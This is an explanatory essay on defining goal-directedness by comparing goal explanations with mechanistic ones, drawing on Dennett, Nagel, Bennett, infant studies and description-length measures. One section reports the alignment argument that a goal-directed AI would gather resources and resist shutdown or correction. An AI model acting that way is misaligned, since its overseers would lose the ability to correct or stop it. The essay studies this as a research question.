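# Defining goal-directedness by how well goals explain behaviour

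## The definition and where it comes from

Goal-directedness is the property of pursuing a goal. Nearly everyone would grant it to a mouse looking for food and deny it to a stone rolling down a hill, but no account of what makes the difference has won general agreement. One account has its roots in the philosophy of mind. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, have taken it up and tried to turn it into mathematics. It makes goal-directedness a matter of comparing explanations:

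*A system is goal-directed to the degree that a goal explains its behaviour better than any other explanation does.*

A goal explanation derives a system's behaviour from what the system pursues. For example, we might explain that a mouse turned right because it wants cheese and the cheese is on the right. Rival explanations for the same turn include the wiring of the mouse's brain, a habit of turning right, and chance.

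Four words in the definition need clarifying. "Degree" implies that goal-directedness comes in amounts, but it is not obvious what there is more or less of. A wide gap between two explanations might mean that the system pursues its goal very reliably, or only that somebody watched it for a long time. "Better" could mean more accurate, shorter, or quicker to work out, and these don't always go together. A complete list of everything a mouse did yesterday is perfectly accurate but doesn't help predict what it will do tomorrow. "Explains" depends on who is explaining, since someone with more information might explain the same behaviour differently. Finally, "other" leaves open which explanations the goal is compared with. It is easy to do better than chance and very hard to do better than a full wiring diagram.

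Intuitions about whether something has a goal are clearer in some cases than in others. A falling stone seems to have none. A thermostat turns the boiler on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. People readily say it is trying to keep the room at twenty degrees, though many would take that back if pressed. A neural network that plays the board game Go well by taking in the current position and returning a move, without looking ahead, is also a hard case. Its moves fit together as an attempt to win, yet each is only a reaction to the board. A mouse that finds some cheese, and finds it again after somebody has moved it, seems as clear an example of pursuing a goal as any.

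The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy has suggested that such intuitions play the same role in philosophy as experimental data do in science. A definition should agree with them in the obvious cases, here the stone and the mouse, but has some room to differ from them in the other two.

### Environment, policy and utility function

The formal versions of the definition rely on three terms, all of which the mouse example can illustrate. The mouse is in a corridor that forks, and a coin toss determines whether the cheese is at the end of the left or the right branch. The mouse can smell which branch has the cheese.

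The *environment* consists of the situations that can arise (cheese left, cheese right), the actions open to the mouse in each situation (go left, go right), and what follows from each action. A *policy* gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of taking action $a$ in situation $s$. For example, a mouse might go towards the cheese nine times in ten, whichever side it is on, or it might always turn right. A *utility function* scores outcomes by how far they satisfy a goal, say 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 for reaching an empty branch.

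Together these determine a policy's expected utility, which is its average score in the environment. The first mouse scores $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.9$. The mouse that always turns right scores 0.5, because the cheese is on the right half the time. A mouse that picks a branch at random also scores 0.5, so the score alone does not distinguish habit from chance.

Neither "policy" nor "utility function" implies anything about what goes on in the mouse's head. Even the stone has a policy, which is to take the same action in every situation. An observer uses a utility function to state a goal exactly enough to derive predictions from it. The observer picks a utility function, works out what policy to expect from it, and compares that with the mouse's actual policy. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), which presents one of the main formal versions of the definition, does this for every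 level of competence that an agent with the given utility function could have, so a clumsy mouse can also count as pursuing cheese.

### Dennett's three stances

The idea of testing for goals by how well they predict behaviour goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) considered how a person playing chess against a computer might predict its next move. From the *physical stance*, the player would start from the machine's physical state and use the laws of nature to trace the input energies through its circuits to the resulting move. This would work in principle but is hopeless in practice. From the *design stance*, the player would rely on knowing what each part is for and assume that it works properly. Someone who knew the program, for example, could follow its instructions by hand. Dennett thought the best chess programs of 1971 were already too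 complex for their own designers to predict this way. That leaves the *intentional stance*, in which the player treats the machine as a rational opponent and asks what the best move would be, given its goals, the rules, and its information about the position.

Each step up, from the physical stance to the design stance to the intentional stance, makes prediction easier but adds an assumption that can fail. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, gives the example of an alarm clock. Almost anyone can predict when it will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but if somebody fills it with liquid helium, predicting what it will do requires physics. The intentional stance can also fail when a machine breaks down, or when it is poorly designed. For example, predicting that a chess computer will play the best move fails whenever it plays a bad one. A person can switch between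 stances as the task requires. The chess computer's opponent does well with the intentional stance, an engineer redesigning it with the design stance, and a repairman with the physical stance.

The later paper explains how to use the intentional stance. The predictor first decides to treat the thing as a rational agent, then works out what it ought to believe and want, given its place in the world and its purpose. As a first rule, the predictor credits it with the truths that are relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. The predictor then expects it to act to further its desires in light of its beliefs, assuming perfect rationality at first and less where the facts require it. Dennett's 1971 paper gives the example of a mouse that can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another. Anyone can predict which way the mouse will go without studying maze experiments or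 knowing how this mouse was trained.

Predictions from the intentional stance are often imprecise. A typical chess position allows a great many legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen are worth considering. The intentional stance narrows the likely moves to those few, but it can't always identify which one the player will choose. This is still much more informative than knowing only the rules.

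In 1971 Dennett wrote that to call a computer an intentional system is to claim only that one can explain and predict its behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. He considered it misplaced to worry whether the computer "really" has them. By 1981 he was making a stronger claim, that any system whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts is a believer in the fullest sense. He extended the idea to clams, thermostats, apple trees that are "cautious" about concluding that spring has come, and even lightning, which an electrician had described to him as wanting the best way to ground.

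Dennett argues that the test excludes objects when attributing beliefs and desires to them doesn't help us predict what they do. His example is the lectern in front of him. Suppose it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does. But Dennett disqualifies the lectern because we already knew it would do nothing and chose the belief and desire to fit, so we gain no predictive power by attributing them.

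This is where the comparison enters. An accurate goal explanation is not enough; it has to supply something that we would lack without it. The stone fails along with the lectern, and the mouse passes. The thermostat is awkward, since a householder may get some help from thinking about what it "wants" while an engineer who understands the switch gets none. (Dennett denies that this puts belief in the eye of the beholder, on the ground that the success or failure of the stance is itself an objective fact.)

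### Why alignment researchers wanted a definition

According to a familiar argument about advanced AI, more resources will usually help a capable system achieve its goal, whatever that goal is, and the system will probably fail if somebody switches it off or gives it a different goal. A system whose goal is even slightly wrong would therefore have reason to gather resources and resist correction.

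The argument is a forecast about situations that nobody had observed when people first made it, and it depends largely on the premise that the system pursues a goal. However well a table that lists a move for every Go position plays, it gives us no reason to expect that it would resist being switched off.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, questioned the premise in four posts that began in 2018 and ended with *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* (2019). He saw two readings of it. On the first, we say that an impressive system "wants" something because we don't know how it works and a goal is our default model for anything clever. The argument then relies too heavily on a crude model in extreme scenarios. On the second, a goal predicts with high accuracy what the system will do in new situations, and the argument has force. Shah offered intuitions about which behaviour counts as goal-directed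 but admitted that he had no formal definition. He also ruled out the most obvious candidate, maximising some utility function, because any behaviour does that.

Not everyone accepted the conclusions he drew from this. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defended the view that advanced AI will tend to consistently do whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. Coherence arguments start from the observation that an agent with inconsistent preferences works against itself, for example by paying to make a series of trades that leaves it with what it had at the start.

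The more important response for the definition was Ronny Fernandez's *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*. Fernandez grants that Shah's argument is technically sound. Any system can be modelled as a utility maximiser, so the existence of such a model doesn't show whether the system is goal-directed. He instead asks whether the model is the best or simplest explanation of what the system does. This is the comparative definition in outline, and it is unclear whether Fernandez knew of Dennett's work when he proposed it.

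### From one test among five to a definition

Adam Shimi, Michele Campolo and Joe Collman reviewed writing on goal-directedness, both within AI alignment and outside it, and identified five properties for testing any proposed definition. They presented these as assumptions found in the literature and did not claim they were true.

The reviewers' first property is that the goals must be restricted, because if every utility function counts as a goal, everything has one. The second is explainability. A definition should provide a way to explain systems by their goals, and the more goal-directed a system is, the better these explanations should predict its behaviour compared with purely mechanistic ones. The third is generalisation, meaning that the system adapts when its surroundings change, as the mouse does when the cheese moves, rather than acting purely from habit. The fourth is far-sightedness,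 a concern with long-term consequences, which the reviewers found almost only in writing on alignment. It matters there because the benefits of gathering resources come later, if at all.

The last and subtlest property is a link to competence. The reviewers separate the ability to reach the goal from the efficiency of the attempt. A system needs only enough ability for its goal to show in its behaviour; a weak chess player, for example, is trying to win just as much as a strong one. Efficiency, however, should rise with goal-directedness.

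Earlier writers had already used explainability to define goal-directedness, not only to test for it. Besides Dennett, the review cites the physicist Max Tegmark, whose book *Life 3.0* defines goal-oriented behaviour as behaviour more easily explained by its effects than by its cause. Newton's laws and the force of the kick account for the flight of a football, while the player's run is easiest to explain by her wish to score. If the predictive advantage of a goal explanation grows with goal-directedness, it is a short step to defining goal-directedness as that advantage.

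Defining goal-directedness by explainability also accounts, to some extent, for two of the other properties, restricted goals and generalisation. A utility function rigged to fit a particular stretch of behaviour will be about as complicated as the behaviour itself, so it will be no better than other explanations, and this restricts what counts as a goal. Generalisation follows in so far as a good explanation holds up in new situations. Far-sightedness does not follow, since a mouse that cares about nothing beyond the next ten seconds can still be highly goal-directed on this definition. This perhaps suggests that far-sightedness belongs more to the arguments about risk than to the notion of a goal. Shah, commenting on a draft of the review, thought explainability was a reasonable account of what people mean by goals but doubted that we could learn much about AI risk from the resulting definition.

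In *Goal-directedness*, Rogers (2022) explicitly proposes that an agent is goal-directed to the extent that its goals explain its behaviour more efficiently or simply than any explicit or mechanistic description does. Rogers wrote the post, dated 8 January 2022, at the start of a research project supervised by Shimi. It opens *Goal-directedness via explanations*, a series on the forum LessWrong intended to formalise goal-directedness as a foundation for examining the arguments about risk.

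"To the extent" is deliberate, since Rogers did not think it sensible to treat goal-directedness as a yes-or-no property. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a summary of Dennett for alignment researchers, likewise recommends asking how much sense it makes to treat a system as an agent, instead of arguing over whether it is one. The alternative explanation in Rogers's wording is narrower than "any other explanation" because it leaves out chance. This matters because a goal can easily explain behaviour better than chance does and still explain it worse than a simple mechanical rule.

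Rogers already recognised that the comparison is inconclusive for very simple systems. Saying that a ball "wants" to accelerate towards the ground is roughly as simple as describing its fall. The forked corridor has the same problem, since "it seeks cheese" and "it turns towards the smell" are about equally short and predict the same turns. Rogers expected goal-directedness to become clear only as behaviour and surroundings become more complex.

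Separating goal-directedness from competence was also difficult. When a reader's comment seemed to make success part of the definition, Rogers answered with the example of a zebra swimming across a river as fast as it can. The zebra's behaviour should count as equally goal-directed whether or not it is the one the crocodile catches.

A deeper worry is that explanations depend on what the explainer knows. Falling became far easier to explain once people had the notion of gravity, though objects fell just as before. New information can also make a goal a better explanation. Suppose that an agent collects some of a set of apparently identical objects and leaves the rest, seemingly at random. If the explainer may assume a hidden property that only the collected objects have, a simple goal explains the agent's choices. It is hard to say in general when such an assumption is a discovery and when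 it repeats the trick used with the lectern. Rogers hoped for a measure that would change only a little when the environment, the information or the behaviour changed a little, and hoped that in cases like these the extra detail would not decide whether a goal was the better explanation.

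## Goal-pursuit and merely regular behaviour

A marble released anywhere on the inside of a bowl eventually comes to rest at the bottom, and it returns there if nudged. A stone knocked off a cliff reaches the ground from any height, and a gust of wind only changes where it lands. Both end in the same state from many starting points and despite interference, which is roughly what we would say of a mouse that keeps finding the cheese.

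In physics before Newton, heavy things such as stones had their natural place below and smoke had its place above, and people regarded both movements as goal-directed. The philosopher of science Ernest Nagel recalled this in a passage discussed in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*. He thought it an open question whether the modern distinction between systems with goals and systems without them always has an objective basis or sometimes depends on the perspective of the person making it.

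### Looking for goals in the pattern of behaviour

From the 1940s onwards, several scientists and philosophers tried to distinguish goal-pursuit from merely regular behaviour by looking only at behaviour, without mentioning minds. The founding paper came out of war work. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, describes how Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device was not a success, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as closing the gap between how things are and some other state.

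*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) sorts behaviour by a series of divisions. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy for it. Active behaviour is purposeful if we may interpret it as directed towards a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation in space or time to another object or event. A clock runs in an orderly way but has no final condition to reach, so its behaviour isn't purposeful. The behaviour of a torpedo that homes in on its target is purposeful. The torpedo also uses *negative feedback*, which means that it corrects its course according to its remaining distance from the goal. A snake striking at a frog probably doesn't use negative feedback, because the strike is over before any signal from its eyes could adjust it.

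Feedback doesn't guarantee that a machine will reach its goal. Suppose a machine chases a moving light and overshoots. It then receives a stronger signal to turn back, overshoots further in the other direction, and swings more and more widely until it misses the light altogether. The paper compares this with patients with a disease of the cerebellum, whose hands shake harder as they bring a glass of water to their mouths.

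The first division excludes the stone and the marble as passive, since their energy comes from whatever lifted or pushed them. Excluding them is right, but the reason is doubtful, because Rosenblueth and colleagues also class a bird's soaring flight as passive, and a soaring hawk may well be hunting. Their definition of purpose depends on the phrase "may be interpreted", which they admit is vague. We can interpret the marble as heading for the bottom of the bowl, and they don't explain what would make that a bad interpretation.

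Later writers gave more exact accounts. In 1950, Gerd Sommerhoff defined a response as adapted to its circumstances if different circumstances, within some range, would have produced a different response that led to the same outcome. Richard Braithwaite emphasised in 1953 that a goal-directed system can reach the same end by many routes and under many conditions. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby 2024) sets out the two properties at the centre of this literature. A system is *plastic* with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting positions or along different causal paths. It is *persistent* if it compensates for disturbances that would otherwise have kept it from the outcome. For example, a falcon heads for its prey from anywhere in a field (plasticity) and changes course when the prey moves (persistence).

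The marble, however, is also plastic and persistent. Nagel conceded that these two tests would count nearly every process that restores an equilibrium as goal-directed, so he added a requirement of independence. This means that, within limits, any value of one of the controlling variables must be compatible with any value of the others at the same moment.

Nagel's main example was the mechanism that keeps the water content of a mammal's blood at about 90 per cent. When the animal drinks or perspires, its kidneys change how fast they remove water, and its muscles change how fast they release it. No general law of nature links these two rates. For a marble in a bowl, by contrast, displacement determines how strongly gravity pulls it back. *Review of Ernest Nagel, Teleology Revisited and Other Essays* calls all three requirements reasonable.

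### Why complexity is not enough

Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, tests the requirement of independence on a series of pendulums. An ordinary pendulum behaves like the marble, returning to rest after every push. If the bob hangs from a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature, two independent variables, temperature and gravity, govern the motion, but the pendulum still has no goal. Requiring two independent forces that both pull the system back doesn't solve the problem, because a steel bob with a magnet underneath meets that requirement and has no goal either. Requiring the forces to work in coordination excludes the magnetic pendulum, but it also excludes the kidneys and muscles, since each responds to the water in the blood and not to the other.

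Nagel's own revision allowed a system's disturbances and corrections to depend on each other as long as the system itself creates the dependence. His example was the Watt governor, which uses spinning arms to control the speed of a steam engine. If the governor is disconnected, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of its arms, so the connection comes from how the machine is built and not from the laws of nature alone. Bedau replies that the marble's compensation also depends on how its system is built, because the marble no longer returns to a resting point if the bowl is broken.

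Also requiring the link between disturbance and correction to be complicated and indirect would not rule out every system that lacks a goal. Bedau's counterexample is a pendulum that hangs from another pendulum in a gravity-free chamber, above an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall. The length of its rubber band depends on the number of vehicles crossing the Golden Gate Bridge. The causal connections are complicated and very indirect, but nothing in the chamber is pursuing a goal.

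These examples are convincing evidence that goal-directedness is not just a certain amount of complexity. Bedau concludes that the missing element is value, because goal-directed behaviour typically benefits something, such as the animal that gets fed. If a creature used a marble in a bowl as its organ of balance, the marble would belong to a goal-directed system even though it rolled exactly as before. Some cases fit this account badly. Tugby repeats Rosenblueth and Wiener's example of a weapon that turns out, contrary to its designers' intentions, to be organised to kill innocent victims. The weapon still seems to pursue its victims even though it may benefit nobody.

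One could instead call the marble goal-directed to a very small degree. It returns to the bottom only from places inside the bowl, whereas a homing missile can correct for a much wider range of disturbances. Nagel resisted this because the notion would then apply to nearly everything and no longer distinguish goal-directed systems from others.

The comparative definition offers another way to distinguish goal-pursuit from merely regular behaviour. For the marble and each of Bedau's pendulums, we can predict the motion from the forces on the moving part, and adding that it "wants" to be at the bottom lets us predict nothing more. Complexity matters only if it makes the rival explanations worse but not the goal explanation.

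### Goals that are never reached

Defining goal-directedness by plasticity and persistence also makes it depend too much on success. A machine that always overshoots its target never reaches it by any route, so on these accounts it is hard to distinguish from a machine with no target. Tugby discusses Israel Scheffler's example of a cat that crouches in front of a mousehole from which nothing emerges. The cat is presumably after a mouse, but its crouching is also compatible with wanting to catch a bird.

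The object of a goal may not exist. Chemists might spend years searching for an element that isn't there. No causal path leads to finding it, and it cannot send back the signals that a feedback-based account requires to guide the search.

An obvious repair is to consider what the cat would have done in other circumstances, but this has two problems. The idea is that a mouse may be the cat's goal because the cat would have chased one if it had appeared. But suppose that the cat's owner would have put down some salmon at the same moment, and that the cat much prefers salmon. Then the cat would not have caught the mouse, although it was waiting for one. The repair also gives the cat too many goals. Scheffler points out that the cat would have gone after a bowl of cream if one had appeared, but this doesn't mean it was crouching there for cream.

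We could add that the cat would have caught the mouse *if nothing had got in the way*. But a complete list of possible obstacles would never end, and if we define an obstacle as anything that stops the cat from catching the mouse, the claim becomes trivial. Tugby doesn't rule out a better formulation, but he takes these difficulties as a reason to explore the view that goal-directedness is a real property of some systems that we can't reduce to such facts.

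The comparative definition is less vulnerable to this objection because a goal explanation has to account for what a system does, whether or not the system achieves the goal. The hypothesis that a cat is waiting for a mouse explains why it chose a spot by a mousehole and why it keeps still. The hypothesis that it is waiting for cream explains neither, because a mousehole is not a source of cream. Two hypotheses may still fit a single crouch equally well, in which case we would need to observe more of the cat's behaviour.

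### Bennett's condition

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett approached the problem from the side of explanation. He asked what entitles us to mention an animal's goals at all if chemistry can in principle explain each of its movements. His argument has five steps, which Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, presents in more detail:

1. Chemical and mechanical explanations rest on wider and deeper principles than explanations by thoughts and wants, and in theory they can be more precise. Other things being equal, we should prefer them.
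2. A goal explanation therefore needs something else in its favour. It can't be that some movements have no chemical explanation, because all of them do. We may simply not know the chemistry, but that would be a poor foundation for talk of beliefs and desires.
3. What a goal explanation can offer is unity. It can group together episodes that have nothing distinctive in common from a mechanical point of view.
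4. If one mechanism already covers the same episodes, the goal adds no unity.
5. So a goal explanation is legitimate only if it covers a class of cases that no single mechanical generalisation covers.

Bennett calls this conclusion the *unity condition*, and the thermostat fails it. We could say that a thermostat does what it can to keep the room close to 68 degrees Fahrenheit. But we could also say that its switch closes whenever its temperature falls to 66 and opens whenever it rises to 70. The second explanation covers all the same behaviour without mentioning a goal, so Bennett concludes that we should reject the goal explanation as false.

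The switch rule predicts the thermostat's behaviour slightly better. Suppose the boiler is off and the temperature has dropped to 67. A simple desire for 68 degrees would lead us to expect the boiler to come on, while the rule correctly predicts that it will stay off until 66. We could match the rule's predictions by attributing a more complicated desire to the thermostat, but we would be copying that desire from the rule.

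The distinction between goal-pursuit and merely regular behaviour depends largely on what counts as a single mechanism. For Bennett, a mechanical generalisation links one kind of sensory input to one kind of movement, allowing for a few adjustable settings. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, gives the example of an animal that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. This may well get it fed, but we can explain the behaviour using only the chemical and the movement. A chameleon shooting out its tongue at a fly looks more like a creature acting on a desire. Bennett thinks we would react with "Oh, so that's all it was!" if we discovered that a simple causal link between the fly's position and the tongue's movement controlled all of it.

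An animal may get food by running, climbing, digging, swimming or keeping still, depending on what it sees, hears and smells. Every situation where it does one of these things gives it evidence that it can do something to get food, but no single sensory stimulus is common to them all. The movements have in common only that they are likely to bring food. We can't describe this pattern without mentioning food as the thing the animal gets, and this justifies explaining the behaviour by a goal. The goal explanation also lets us make predictions such as "It will go after that rabbit somehow", which no account of a particular reflex would give.

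Two objections helped Bennett clarify the condition. Donald Davidson took him to imply that an animal could lose its goals when somebody discovered the mechanism behind its behaviour. Bennett replied that whether the animal has goals depends on whether there is a single mechanism, not on whether anyone knows about it. Christopher Peacocke objected that a creature with only one way of catching flies would have no genuine goal. Bennett accepted this for a creature that also responds to only one kind of stimulus, but said that a creature that makes the same movement in response to many kinds of clue can satisfy the condition.

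If the mouse in the forked corridor only ever turns towards the smell of cheese, it fails the test, as the chameleon does, because it responds to one kind of stimulus with one kind of movement, and only the side varies. It passes only if we also count what it does elsewhere, such as climbing to a shelf for cheese it can see or gnawing through a box for cheese it remembers. Bennett makes this a matter of degree. The goal explanation is fully justified when thousands of mechanisms produce one pattern of goal-seeking, and between one mechanism and thousands there are cases where it is permissible but not very good.

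Unity alone doesn't guarantee prediction, as Bennett recognises. He imagines a man, Joe, who hates about forty cities, each for a different reason. By coincidence, they are exactly the cities he knows whose governments have a ward system. The ward system unites his hatreds but gives us no reason to expect him to hate the next such city he encounters. An animal's many ways of getting food might in principle be the same sort of coincidence.

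To rule this out, we need a reason why the animal has *a lot of mechanisms that get it food*, and Bennett offers two. Evolution may have preserved the mechanisms because they got food, or the animal may learn from experience which actions get it food. Either would give us reason to expect that the animal has ways of getting food that we haven't yet seen.

### Dennett on the thermostat

Dennett is more willing to attribute beliefs and desires to a thermostat. From the intentional stance, as Bennett reports it, a thermostat that turns the heating on at midday has noticed that the room is colder than the 65 degrees it wants, and it believes that closing its switch will warm the room. In *True Believers*, Dennett treats the thermostat as one of the simplest things we can describe this way. He imagines giving it more and more ways to sense and influence its surroundings, and he finds no point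 at which it suddenly starts to have real beliefs.

In *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality* (1993), Dennett replies to Bennett that all intentional systems, human or otherwise, only approximate a perfect one, which would respond to what is appropriate as a matter of principle. Some approximate it better than others. He also doubts that the unity condition can settle the matter, because one theorist's unifying concept may strike another as an inflated label for a list of reflexes. Bennett's further appeal to evolution or learning seems right to him, but not very different from his own view.

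Much of the disagreement is about what a goal explanation has to beat. Dennett asks whether it helps somebody, such as the householder, to predict the thermostat. Bennett compares it with the best mechanical generalisation, whether or not the householder knows it. The comparative definition gives the same verdict as Bennett as long as the switch rule is among the rival explanations. A measure that compares goals only with chance would be more likely to count the thermostat as goal-directed. Dennett's doubt about lists of reflexes remains, because any finite stretch of behaviour fits some list. To prefer the goal, we need a reason to count the list's length against it.

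### The best available means

Neither the marble nor the thermostat chooses between ways of reaching its supposed goal. That choice is central to the psychologists Gergely Csibra and György Gergely's account of how people recognise goals. In 1998 they published the principle that a goal explains an action if and only if we see the action as the most justifiable way of reaching that goal in the actual circumstances. The lecture notes *The Teleological Stance* examine this principle.

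To explain behaviour by a goal, an observer starts with the means that somebody has adopted and looks for an outcome for which it would have been the best choice, whereas a planner starts with the goal and looks for the best available means. If a woman walks around a pond to reach a bench, the pond explains why she didn't walk straight there. If she makes the same detour across an empty lawn, the bench no longer explains her path very well, and we start to look for another goal.

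The principle needs some restrictions. Pouring tea into a mug is also an excellent way to displace a certain volume of air. *The Teleological Stance* therefore adds that the outcome must be desirable and that no comparably desirable outcome fits the action equally well. The observer's judgement of what is efficient must also match the agent's ability to choose well. Csibra and Gergely suggest that infants, who can't calculate how much effort a movement takes, could use rough substitutes such as the length of the path or the number of steps.

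In 1995, Gergely, Csibra and two colleagues published an experiment testing whether one-year-olds reason in this way. The infants repeatedly watched an animation of a small circle jumping over a barrier to reach a large circle, until they lost interest. The experimenters then removed the barrier and showed two new scenes. In one, the small circle made the same jump, and in the other, it went straight across. The infants looked longer at the familiar jump, as if they had expected the circle to take the shorter path now that it could. If they had learned only the movement, the straight path should have surprised them more.

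A control group had seen the same jumps with the barrier out of the way, so jumping was never necessary. These infants showed no such difference, which suggests that the other infants were not simply reacting to jumps over empty space. Looking time is an indirect measure of what infants expect, and the experiment concerns how they explain behaviour, not whether the circle, which was a drawing, has a goal. But the experiment separates a goal from a habitual movement by changing an obstacle, and we can do the same with the other examples.

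### Changing the obstacles

If a goal explains behaviour better than a rule about movements does, it should still explain the behaviour when a change in obstacles requires different movements. If the behaviour is merely regular, the rule should still explain it after such a change, and an explanation based on the goal should need exceptions.

Suppose we glue a ridge partway up the inside of the bowl. A marble released gently just above the ridge comes to rest behind it. "It seeks the bottom" now needs an exception, but "it rolls down whatever slope it is on and stops where it can roll no lower" still fits. Similarly, a stone that lands on a ledge stays there instead of moving sideways and falling the rest of the way.

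Placing a candle under the thermostat is a better test than opening a window, because both descriptions predict that the boiler will run for longer when a window is open. With the candle there, the room keeps getting colder while the switch stays open, so the thermostat is no longer doing what it can to keep the room near 68 degrees. Bennett's rule still holds, because it refers to the thermostat's own temperature.

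We could use sawdust to block the branch of the mouse's corridor that has the cheese, then put the cheese on a platform, and then cover the floor with shallow water. If the mouse digs, climbs and wades, the explanation "it gets to the cheese by the best way it can find" covers all three cases unchanged, while a rule about turning towards the smell would need a new clause each time. A mouse that only had a habit of turning right would keep turning right wherever the cheese was, and one that always followed the left-hand wall would find the cheese in some mazes and go round in circles in others.

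The test is fair only if there is a way past the obstacles that the system could know about and is able to take. A mouse that fails to get past a steel door may want the cheese just as much as before. We also need to write the descriptions down before we watch the mouse. Once we have seen it dig, climb and wade, we can make the rule fit perfectly by adding a clause for each, but those clauses won't help us predict what the mouse will do if we put the cheese in a paper bag.

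## What makes one explanation of behaviour better than another

If we add a clause to a rule each time the mouse does something the rule didn't predict, the rule will describe the mouse's past behaviour at least as accurately as any goal could. If accuracy about the past were the only standard, a goal would never be the better explanation, and nothing would be goal-directed. The comparative definition needs other standards and a way to weigh them against accuracy.

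### Accuracy, range, brevity and effort

In *Goal-directedness via explanations*, Rogers settled on three criteria for a good explanation. It should be accurate, meaning that its predictions come true and cover what happens. It should also be powerful, meaning that it makes many predictions about things nobody has observed yet, and it should be simple. A reader's comment led Rogers to acknowledge a fourth consideration, which is how hard it is to work out what an explanation predicts. For example, the equations of particle physics are compact for what they cover and apply to any animal, but nobody could use them to calculate which way a mouse will turn.

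Accuracy can be measured in different ways. Suppose one explanation predicts an animal's route exactly but always one step late, while another is right half the time and occasionally goes badly wrong. Which is more accurate depends on how we measure the distance between the predicted route and the actual one.

An animal may also pursue a goal badly, which makes the goal harder to recognise as the explanation. Rogers gives the example of a wasp that flies into a trap baited with sugar syrup. The best policy for collecting syrup would avoid the trap, because the trap kills the wasp, so wanting syrup looks like a poor explanation if we compare the wasp's path with the best one. We could instead score the wasp's behaviour by how much syrup it gets. Rogers first hoped that this would help, but concluded in the next post that "it wants to be in the trap" would still rank as the better explanation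 unless the syrup explanation also allowed for the limits of what the wasp knows.

An explanation may cover only some aspects of behaviour. For example, a theory of gravity predicts how a charged particle in a vertical magnetic field will move up and down, but not how it will move sideways. It may also hold only in some circumstances. To allow for this, Rogers proposes averaging an explanation's accuracy over the circumstances that could arise. In simplified notation, the score of an explanation $E$ is

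$$Q(E) = \sum_s \eta(s)\,A(E,s)$$

where $\eta(s)$ is the proportion of cases in which circumstance $s$ arises and $A(E,s)$ is the accuracy of $E$ in that circumstance. If a rule about turning towards smells is always right in open corridors and right a fifth of the time in blocked ones (invented figures), and half of all corridors are blocked, it scores 0.6. The catch is that we have to know in advance which circumstances matter, and people have often discovered this only when an explanation failed.

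An explanation that does well by one of these standards often does badly by another. A list of the turns a mouse made yesterday is accurate but covers no other situation. Physics covers the most situations, but applying it to the mouse would take an impossible amount of work. "It gets to the cheese" covers more situations than "it turns towards the smell of cheese", but it is harder to apply, because we must first work out how the mouse could get past each obstacle. It may also leave open which of several routes the mouse will take.

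Rogers's criteria do not include whether an explanation describes the true mechanism. If we explain a robot's behaviour by a simple algorithm and then discover that the robot runs a more complicated one with the same effects, the simple algorithm is still the better explanation by these criteria. Someone at a conference suggested to Rogers that we also prefer explanations that identify causes to ones that only compress the observations. Rogers found this plausible but did not see how to add it to the criteria.

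### Measuring explanations in bits

We can combine accuracy and brevity by measuring both in bits. A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Suppose that we want to send somebody a complete record of a mouse's behaviour, and that the recipient already knows the maze and where the cheese was each time. We could first send an explanation and then send the corrections that turn its predictions into what the mouse actually did. The *two-part description length* is the length of the whole message:

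$$L(E) + L(B \mid E)$$

Here $L(E)$ is the number of bits it takes to state the explanation in some fixed language, and $L(B \mid E)$ is the number it takes to correct its errors about the behaviour $B$. For an explanation that gives probabilities, the second part is $-\log_2 P(B \mid E)$, so behaviour that the explanation made likely needs little correction. The best explanation is the one with the smallest total. (A Bayesian can read the same sum as a prior probability that halves with every extra bit, multiplied by the probability that the explanation gave to the behaviour.)

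Suppose a mouse chooses between left and right 20 times. The cheese is on the right in ten of these choices, and the mouse goes to the cheese every time. The table compares five explanations of this behaviour. The figures for stating the explanations are invented, and the figures for correcting them follow from the example.

| Explanation | Bits to state | Bits to correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
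| Each choice is a coin toss | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| It always turns right | 3 | 22 | 25 |
| It wants to make exactly these 20 turns | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| It wants to reach the cheese | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| It turns towards the smell of cheese | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The coin-toss explanation gives each choice a probability of one half, so correcting it takes one bit per choice, or 20 bits for all 20 choices. "It always turns right" is wrong ten times. Correcting it takes about 4.4 bits to state the number of exceptions (from 0 to 20) and about 17.5 more to identify them, or about 21.9 bits in total. This explanation therefore does worse than chance, even though it is short.

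The goal of making exactly these 20 turns is as accurate as the goal of reaching the cheese, so both save the 20 bits of correction that chance requires. But stating the first goal means listing the turns, which takes about 20 bits and cancels the saving. Stating the second takes 6 bits, which leaves a net saving of 14. The rule about smell saves one bit more, but that difference isn't meaningful because the figures are invented.

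One reason to count length against an explanation is that long explanations can fit by luck. We can state at most 64 explanations in six bits. If the mouse had been choosing at random, the probability that any of them would fit all 20 choices would be at most $64/2^{20}$, or about one in 16,000. By contrast, there is a 20-bit list for every possible sequence of 20 choices, so one of them is certain to fit whatever the mouse does. Fitting the choices is therefore evidence for a short explanation, but not for a list or for a rule that gained a clause each time the mouse did something unexpected.

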